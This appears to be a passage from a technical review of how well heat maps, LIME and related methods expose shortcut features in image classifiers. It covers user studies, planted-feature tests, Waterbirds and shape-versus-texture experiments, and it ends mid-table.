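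Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heat map shows which region matters, but not which of its features matter. Highlighting the snow is enough to suggest the snow rule, but highlighting the ears of both kinds of fox doesn't reveal whether the network uses their length, shape or colour. Their finding that methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation. That correlation rests on only three tasks, though, so other differences between the tasks might explain it.

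They also compared people's results with the methods' deletion scores and found that methods with better scores did not help people more. In the husky and leaf tasks, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, used the same kind of test with 465 people to evaluate explanations based on concepts, which are visual patterns that recur across photos. Their method looks for image regions that switch off an important internal feature of the network when blurred. Participants who saw its explanations predicted the classifier's answers significantly better than those who saw explanations from two older concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers. The improvement was not significant for the foxes. ACE was little or no help. People who saw its explanations averaged 68.7% on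 huskies and wolves and 80.0% on foxes, compared with 68.2% and 85.7% for people who saw no explanation.

### Can people tell when a label is wrong?

An explanation might help someone decide whether to accept a particular label even if they don't know the classifier's rule. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 lay users in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each participant saw a photo, a ResNet-34 network's label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training photos of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photo being judged. One type of heat map marked the most prominent object without using the classifier. A third of the photos had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly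 to make the network fail.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for a small part of the photo that gives the highest score for the class. On ImageNet, the similar photos helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map, and the three heat maps didn't differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar photos made people significantly worse at judging the labels. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group's score on dogs.

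Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos in their natural proportions. People who saw only the confidence scores got 84.8% right, and heat maps raised this by a few points. The map that ignored the classifier helped about as much, so at least part of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the object. In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% and the six who used similar photos averaged 76.7%.

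### Wider evidence and studies since 2025

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heat maps and similar highlighting, seven of which used LIME. Of the 47 studies that compared explanations with no explanations, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some studies reported more than one result. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of how well people performed.

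The benefits were most consistent when people had to detect a bias or bug. In one such study, researchers planted shortcuts and also showed people sound classifiers. The explanations helped, although participants did not fully reject the flawed classifiers. Müller also found that people tend to infer that a label is correct when a heat map highlights an informative region, and that in several studies heat maps led them to accept wrong labels. A LIME picture that highlights a wolf's face could have the same effect, even if the surrogate model fits the classifier poorly.

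Some recent studies test which explanations people like. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared heat maps from an ordinary network with heat maps from one trained to focus on relevant parts of the image. They chose the second network's heat maps in 70.7% of 2,675 comparisons. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether heat maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. Judgments like these can show that a heat map is clear or matches what people expect, but a misleading heat map could score well on both.

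Studies in medicine also show a difference between liking an explanation and deciding better with it. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effects on decisions and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically, were less clear. In several studies, explanations that used examples or concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures.

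## Do heat maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

In the husky study, some students suspected the snow before they saw any explanations. Someone checking a new classifier may have no such suspicion and have to notice the shortcut in the explanations. This works only if the explanations highlight what the classifier uses. Researchers test this with planted shortcuts, which are spurious features they add to the training images so that they know what the network relies on. Several of these tests examine heat maps calculated from the network's gradients and don't include LIME.

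### How gradient-based heat maps work

Like integrated gradients, these heat maps use the gradients of the class score. One backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training, gives the gradients for every pixel. A simple gradient map therefore takes far less computing than LIME, which runs the network on many masked copies of the image.

The simplest heat map adds up the absolute values of the gradients for the three colours at each pixel. The result is usually grainy, because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by averaging the gradients over many copies of the photo, often 50, each with random noise added. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a faithful heat map need not be smooth.

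Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Most image networks contain units that output their input if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. In an ordinary backward pass, such a unit sends the gradient back only if its input was positive. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. If a unit's input was 2 and the gradient from the layer above is −0.3, the ordinary pass sends back −0.3 and the guided pass sends back 0. This discards evidence against the class at every layer and tends to leave crisp outlines.

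Grad-CAM works with the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer consists of many small grids of numbers, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM gives feature map k a weight αₖ, which is the score's average gradient over the cells of that map. The heat in each cell is then

max(0, sum over k of αₖ × Aₖ),

where Aₖ is the value of feature map k in that cell. Suppose one map responds to fur and has a weight of 0.2, while another responds to snow and has a weight of 0.9. A cell where only the fur map is active, with a value of 1, gets a heat of 0.2, and a similar cell of snow gets 0.9. Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the photo. For a ResNet-34 and a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and a small tag appears as a large smudge.

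### Randomising the network

A heat map can look sensible without depending on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photo without using a network. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to the traced edges.

They then replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a heat map that stays the same cannot reflect what it learned. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation gave the same picture no matter how many layers had random weights.

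Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline image. Its maps still showed a bird's outline after several of the network's blocks had random weights, even though the ranking of pixels by signed attribution was soon unrelated to the original. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the persistent outline to the multiplication. When a handwritten digit has a black background and the baseline is also black, every background pixel gets 0 whatever its gradient, so the digit stands out even in a random network's map.

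In their other check, they shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of a digit.

A heat map that fails these checks is of little use for finding shortcuts. Passing them is weaker evidence that a map is useful, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the image. LIME is less likely to fail the checks because it uses only the classifier's scores, which change when the weights do.

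*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the result for guided backpropagation and found that the outcome of the weight check depends on the images and the task. Its tests used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. If a picture contains only one object, a faithful map and a meaningless one may both outline it.

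Researchers still use the weight check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image network and found little similarity between the maps from before and after the weights were randomised. The paper took this to suggest that the highlighted regions were what the network used. The check shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which they could do without highlighting the regions the network used.

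### Planted backgrounds

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tests whether heat maps point to the right place. The researchers pasted every bird in a collection onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network also sorted 97% of skies and forests with no animal in them into the matching classes, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

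They compared 15 kinds of explanation, including LIME, with an ideal map that highlights the whole background and none of the animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored 0.59, and integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.70. On a more lenient standard, LIME scored 0.88 and no method scored below 0.78. That standard weights the ideal map by the method's own heat map for the same background without an animal, so it partly compares each method with itself.

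Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could diagnose the planted background. Zhou and colleagues dispute the standard used to reach that conclusion. They trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it was accurate on animals alone, on backgrounds alone and on both together. If a network uses both, a map that highlights only the background is wrong. They add that a background with the dog cut out still contains information about the dog, because the hole is dog-shaped.

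In the 2020 study, 54 people also acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photos, labels and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. For a sound classifier, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For one that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Many participants said that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants rejected other faulty classifiers, such as one with random weights in its top layer, much more firmly, mostly because the labels were visibly wrong. When a classifier relies on a shortcut, its labels can look right as long as the spurious feature and the correct label go together.

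### Randomised bird labels

Zhou and colleagues tried to guarantee that a network relies on the planted feature. They collected 1,200 photos of each of several bird species and trained ResNet-34 networks to tell two similar species apart. Before training, they replaced every label with the result of a coin toss, so nothing about the birds could predict the label. They then altered only the photos now labelled "positive". Depending on the network, they blurred the edges of the photo, dimmed its centre, shifted the colours in a stripe, added noise to a stripe, or stamped on a watermark that read "IMG" and four digits.

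A network that ignores the alteration can't expect to get more than 50% right. The chance that it gets 95% of 200 test photos right by luck is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Any network that accurate must therefore be using the altered area, and nearly all of a faithful heat map's attribution should fall inside it. Zhou and colleagues measured

attribution share = (sum of |sᵢ| over pixels in the area) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels),

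where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. The area includes every place where the alteration could appear. If a watermark can be anywhere in a rectangle, a network may output "negative" because the rectangle is empty, and a map that highlights the empty rectangle is then correct.

They trained 100 networks, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested five methods on those 70: gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients. None consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the altered area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but the area covered an average of 40% of the photo, so a random heat map would put 40% there. Per pixel, SHAP gave the altered area about 3.3 times as much attribution as the rest. That is a real signal, but someone who doesn't know where to look could easily miss it.

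Zhou and colleagues ran LIME using the default software with Quickshift superpixels and took the absolute values of the weights. Their appendix plots LIME's results for each alteration but gives no average. The default settings probably made some alterations hard to detect. When the network relies on a blurred border, filling a blurred superpixel with its average colour leaves it about as blurred as before, so the score may hardly change.

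The methods often did worse when the network relied on a feature's absence. For example, a network can learn to output "negative" when a photo has no watermark. LIME works by hiding parts of the photo, which is unlikely to create a watermark, so the score for an unmarked photo may stay the same whatever LIME hides. The Utrecht reproduction of the husky experiment had the same problem with a photo without snow.

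Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, but no method reliably found the faint alterations, which people most need help finding.

For another 120 networks, the labels kept some connection to the species. If a label matches the species with probability r, a network given only the unaltered part of the photo can get at most a fraction r of the labels right, while one given the alteration can get them all right. Splitting the credit for accuracy by Shapley's rule gives the altered area a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70% at r = 0.8. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution share fell as r rose, as it should. Gradient maps followed the expected range only for watermarks, and for the other alterations even SHAP didn't follow the pattern.

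Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method before using it on the classifier they care about. The test is to train another classifier that must use a known feature, then check that the method highlights that feature. This can expose a method that misses tags or blurs, though success on a watermark is little evidence that the method would find fainter features.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

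Even a faithful heat map may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. They gave one class of training images a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" appeared only on those from the pre-puberty group.

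To check whether a network relied on a planted feature, they defined its spurious score as the share of images that switched to the affected class when the feature was added. They used only images that lacked the feature and that the network had assigned to another class. For example, if a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty, its spurious score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any planted feature, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

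They tested gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LIME. Three measures, all based on SSIM, compare the heat maps:

- Known-signal detection compares a spurious network's map of an image that has the feature with an ideal map that highlights only the feature. High is good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network on images without the feature. High is bad, because the maps give no warning.
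- False alarm compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network on images with the feature. High is bad, because the normal network looks as if it uses the feature too.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Heat map | Known signal, tag | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Known signal, blur | Cause for concern, blur | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
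| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Known-signal detection for the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 on knees and from 0.71 to 0.88 on dogs. By the paper's rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. The maps therefore highlighted a visible tag when it was present, but mostly did not highlight the blurred background.

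The normal networks' maps also highlighted the tag, though those networks ignored it. The maps' similarity to the ideal map for a spurious network was 0.41 to 0.63 on the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on dogs. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless adding or removing it changes the label. *Feature salience - not task-informativeness - drives machine learning model explanations* (2026) reports a similar finding from experiments with watermarks and changes in lightness.

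Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning when the feature is missing from the image. But the cause-for-concern scores are hard to interpret because the table doesn't show how much the maps of two normal networks differ. A score of 0.37 means that the two networks' maps looked quite different, but without that comparison a user couldn't tell whether the difference was a warning or ordinary variation.

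LIME's performance here would depend on whether a superpixel isolated the feature. Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on the altered images for a different method. The algorithms picked out the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

The accompanying study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw scores for concepts the researchers had chosen in advance, and some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the labels. The table gives the median ratings.

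| Shown with the labels | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected the spurious classifier, and only when warned. SmoothGrad had some effect on unwarned participants, who gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while the control group gave both a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and that rating wouldn't stop a hospital from using the classifier.

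Heat maps can expose a shortcut only if someone makes one for an image that contains the spurious feature and for the class associated with that feature. A developer who happened to check only untagged X-rays could miss the problem. People can also deliberately build models that mislead LIME and similar methods.

### Can a computer read the maps better?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that heat maps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people don't notice it. They replaced the human judge with a second network, trained to tell whether a heat map came from a classifier that uses a shortcut or from a normal one. The explainer divergence score is this network's accuracy on heat maps from classifiers it hasn't seen, where 0.5 is chance.

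They used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. For each planted feature (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal classifiers. They trained the judge on the integrated-gradients maps of 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The table shows its accuracy on all images and on images that neither contained the feature nor belonged to the class paired with it.

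| Planted feature | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Cardozo and colleagues also made artificial "ideal" maps, which highlighted the stripe when it mattered and the shape when it didn't. On unrelated images, the ideal maps were the same for both kinds of classifier, so the judge could do no better than chance with them. Real maps of unrelated images must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in faint patterns that training on the stripe leaves throughout the network.

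This only partly answers the 2022 study. The judge had seen 140 classifiers labeled with the correct answer, and the spurious ones all relied on the same planted feature that it later had to detect. A developer with one classifier and an unknown shortcut doesn't have such a collection. The study shows that the maps contain the information, but not how to extract it without knowing the shortcut.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the SSIM measures. In their test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, which would suggest excellent maps, but the judge's accuracy on them was 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. Because the values for noise differ so much, SSIM scores from the two studies are not comparable.

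### A network with weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object to tests that alter only the data, because a network may not learn what the researchers intended. They demonstrated this with a network trained on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network labelled both pictures correctly, but when they showed it the objects separately, it got 100% right with the edge objects and 50% with the central ones. A researcher who expected the network to use both objects in each picture would have wrongly rejected a heat map that highlighted only the edge objects.

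The objection is weaker against the bird experiment. Because the labels are randomised, only the altered area gives useful information about them, so an accurate network must use something inside it. The network might still use only the letters of a watermark and ignore the digits, so the experiment can test whether attribution falls in the right area, but not whether it has the right shape within that area.

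Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing every weight themselves. Each image has four speckled patches in different colours on a dark background, and the network outputs the colour with the most pixels. Its basic part detects whether a colour value x is greater than a whole number i:

above(i, x) = max(0, max(0, x − i) − max(0, x − i − 1)).

For whole numbers, above(i, x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To test whether x is exactly 5, the network computes above(4, x) − above(5, x) and sets any negative result to 0. This gives 0 − 0 = 0 for x = 4, 1 − 0 = 1 for x = 5, and 1 − 1 = 0 for x = 6. Another unit adds the results for red, green and blue and subtracts 2, so it is active only if all three match the target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore counts towards the label, every pixel of the other three colours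 counts against it, and the background has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues knew which pixels mattered, so they could score each heat map on precision (the share of its attribution that fell on those pixels) and recall (how fully it covered them). They combined the two into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and set a pass mark of 0.5. LIME failed with Felzenszwalb superpixels. With Quickshift, it passed at 0.5 but failed when they raised the mark to 0.6. With object outlines from Segment Anything, it passed at both marks.

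Superpixels limit LIME's score here. About half the pixels in each patch have the background colour, and LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value. Even a segment that fits a patch perfectly has a precision of only about 0.5, so its F1 score can't exceed about 0.67. Failing at 0.6 is therefore weaker evidence against LIME than it seems, and the differences between segmentations are more informative.

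LIME ranked first of eight methods on the pixels that favour the winning colour, guided backpropagation third and Grad-CAM last. This reverses the 2018 result, in which Grad-CAM passed the checks and guided backpropagation failed. The tests measure different things. Grad-CAM's maps depend on the network's weights but are too coarse to pick out small speckles, whereas guided backpropagation can trace fine detail in an image where only the coloured speckles stand out.

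The hand-set network also imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images. Extra units respond to any colour other than the intended ones, and they feed into the count at random. Pure black triggers these units, although it looks almost identical to the dark background. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour.

This erratic behaviour also makes insertion and deletion scores less reliable. Zhang and colleagues ranked the heat maps by these scores and compared the rankings with the true ranking. With the extra units switched off, the rank correlation was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. With them on, it fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Good insertion scores, like those of the text boxes in the document-image study, may therefore partly reflect how a network reacts to masking.

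Zhang and colleagues concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, so passing their test doesn't show that LIME is faithful for an ordinary classifier. But LIME fails the test with one segmentation and passes it with another, which shows how much the choice of segmentation matters.

### Tests since 2025

Recent experiments conflict on whether a heat map can reveal a spurious feature that is missing from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a 5-by-5-pixel white square to the top left corner of every training image of a car. On test images with the square, the hottest point of the heat map fell on it 96% of the time for gradient maps and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, it still fell on that corner 56% of the time for gradient maps and 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook recommends Grad-CAM for this reason.

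*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a patch planted in training images of sheep. The network labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map gave no sign of the patch. The paper argues that no method that analyses only the test image can show something that isn't in it, so one has to examine the training images. It gives only one Grad-CAM example, which doesn't contradict an average of 92%. But even in the textbook's experiment, a user who saw a hot spot on an empty corner would learn only that something about the corner matters, not that the network's output depends on whether a white square is there.

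Looking at many heat maps together makes a recurring pattern easier to notice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticizes most analyses for examining one image at a time without a statistical test. Its method divides every image into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and tests whether the rankings differ between three networks over a whole dataset. Because the blocks are fixed, the method is better suited to shortcuts that stay in one place, such as a tag in the corner, than to ones that can appear anywhere, such as snow.

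Heat maps sometimes expose an accidental shortcut. In *Seeing Why* (2026), which presents exact evidence maps for quantum and optical image classifiers, the evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the pictures. The cause was a dark line in the top row of pixels, which had an average brightness of 50 in the leopard pictures, compared with 88 one row down and 150 in the top row of other classes. For a typical leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel-wide border that covered 23% of the area.

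The researchers then replaced the border in each picture with that picture's average colour. Accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%, which confirmed that the classifier depended on the border. Trimming 4% from each side of the pictures removed the dark line. This shortcut was easier to find than most because the maps were exact for these classifiers, unlike LIME's approximations, and because the evidence lay outside the leopard. If the spurious feature had been on the animal, the same map would have looked reassuring.

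## What does changing the images show?

The researchers who noticed the dark line above the leopards confirmed that it mattered by painting over it. The same test works without a heat map. A tester states the suspected rule, finds or makes images that the suspected and intended rules would label differently, and counts how often the classifier's labels match each rule. For wolves and huskies, those images are huskies in snow and wolves without snow. If there are more than two classes, some labels will match neither rule, and the tester should count those separately.

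### Paired images and worst-group accuracy

Photos of huskies in snow may differ from other husky photos in more than the snow. The animals might be further away, for example. Paired images avoid this problem by showing the same animal on two backgrounds. The effect of snow is then

average over all pairs of (wolf score with snow − wolf score without snow).

The scores in this example are invented.

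| Animal | Wolf score on snow | Wolf score on grass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Wolf 2 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Husky 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Husky 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | | **0.36** |

Snow raises the score for all four animals but changes the label of only two (wolf 2 and husky 1). A count of changed labels, like the spurious score in the X-ray study, would miss part of the effect. If snow raised some scores and lowered others, the differences could cancel when averaged, so it helps to report their average absolute size as well. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) takes the same difference for a single image but uses the classifier's raw score for the class, which can keep changing when the probability is already close to 1.

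If the two pictures in each pair differ only in the snow, then the snow caused the difference in score. A heat map can't establish this. The result still applies only to the animals and backgrounds in the test.

When pairs aren't available, a tester can sort images into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected feature, and report the lowest accuracy of any group, called the worst-group accuracy. Here is another invented classifier, tested on photos in which snow matches the animal 95% of the time.

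| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 47.5% | 98% |
| Wolf without snow | 2.5% | 64% |
| Husky in snow | 2.5% | 72% |
| Husky without snow | 47.5% | 98% |

The average accuracy is 96.5%, but the worst-group accuracy is 64%. Low worst-group accuracy is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a difference between paired images, because a group can be difficult for other reasons. For example, wolves without snow might be harder to classify because most of them are standing in dark forest.

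### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much networks trained on ordinary photos depend on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photos into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photos. The table gives results for the least and most accurate of five networks trained on ImageNet. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

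| Test images | Least accurate network | Most accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 91.0% | 96.8% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 69.7% | 85.4% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 56.1% | 77.6% |
| Background without the object | 15.7% | 20.6% |

Xiao and colleagues measure the effect of the background as the difference between the second and third rows, which is 13.6 points for one network and 7.8 for the other. They use the second row as the baseline, rather than the original photos, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Even with a matching background, the better network's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, so a comparison with the originals would have more than doubled the apparent effect for that network.

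Two other figures from the study need more caution. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network output the background's class. That figure comes from a search for the worst background, so it doesn't show how often ordinary backgrounds mislead a network. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that networks need the background to classify about 35% of photos. They count a photo if the network labels it correctly but mislabels the same object on a random background. They don't compare this count with the errors networks make when objects are pasted onto matching backgrounds, so the pasting itself probably caused some of the errors.

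They also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, which made the background useless as a clue. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the original photos, but less accurate on the originals.

Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks, including CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairings by how different the object's class was from the background's original class. To measure that difference, they compared the final-layer weights that ten existing classifiers use for the two classes. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the least similar pairings, and it fell for every network. The decline remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and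 for visible edges.

The pattern depends on how one measures difference, though. Distances based on WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, and on CLIP's text each gave a different curve. Accuracy rose as the mismatch grew for some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones. The drop can't be compared directly with the 2020 figures, because the newer test uses ImageNet's detailed classes instead of nine broad ones.

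### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto lakes, oceans or forests. They deliberately put a shortcut in the training set, where 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on water and half is on land.

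Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in several ways. To calculate average accuracy, they weighted the four groups as in the training set.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it fits the training images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
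| Group DRO, with the strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped after one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The three ordinary networks differ by only 3.5 points in average accuracy but by more than 53 in worst-group accuracy. The first labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, yet did badly on new birds from its worst group. This fits the earlier argument that a network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. The penalty and the early stop prevented memorisation in the other two networks, which correctly labelled only 35.7% and 7.1% of the training images in their worst group.

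Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains the network to lower the highest of the four groups' losses instead of the average loss. This requires someone to identify the spurious feature and record which group each training image belongs to. It also requires training images that break the usual pairing of bird and background. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

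Training on captioned images doesn't solve the problem by itself. CLIP, which was trained this way, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% and an average of 60.0% in the same paper. But in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a different CLIP model reached 88.9% on the worst group and 92.9% on average after AFR, a correction that retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the network handles badly. An uncorrected model may therefore score low even when its internal values contain the information needed to recognise the bird.

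A good worst-group score also depends on which groups the tester defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group. The backgrounds and labels still defined the same four groups, but most methods' worst-group accuracy dropped notably.

### Shape against texture

The suspected feature can also be part of the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled that picture "Indian elephant" with 64% probability.

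The shape score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with every photo redrawn in the style of a random painting. Texture no longer helped predict the label, and the shape score rose to 81%. This network classified 60.2% of ordinary photos correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photos raised accuracy to 76.7%.

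Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When ordinary convolutional networks could choose any label they had been trained on, they identified the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed with one another about the textures.

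The background also has a large effect, because style transfer covers the whole picture with the conflicting texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from everything except the object. This raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised images had raised shape scores on the standard test.

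Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead measured how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is missing. They smoothed away the texture, or cut the photo into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid mainly destroys the overall shape, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained.

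| | Texture smoothed | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
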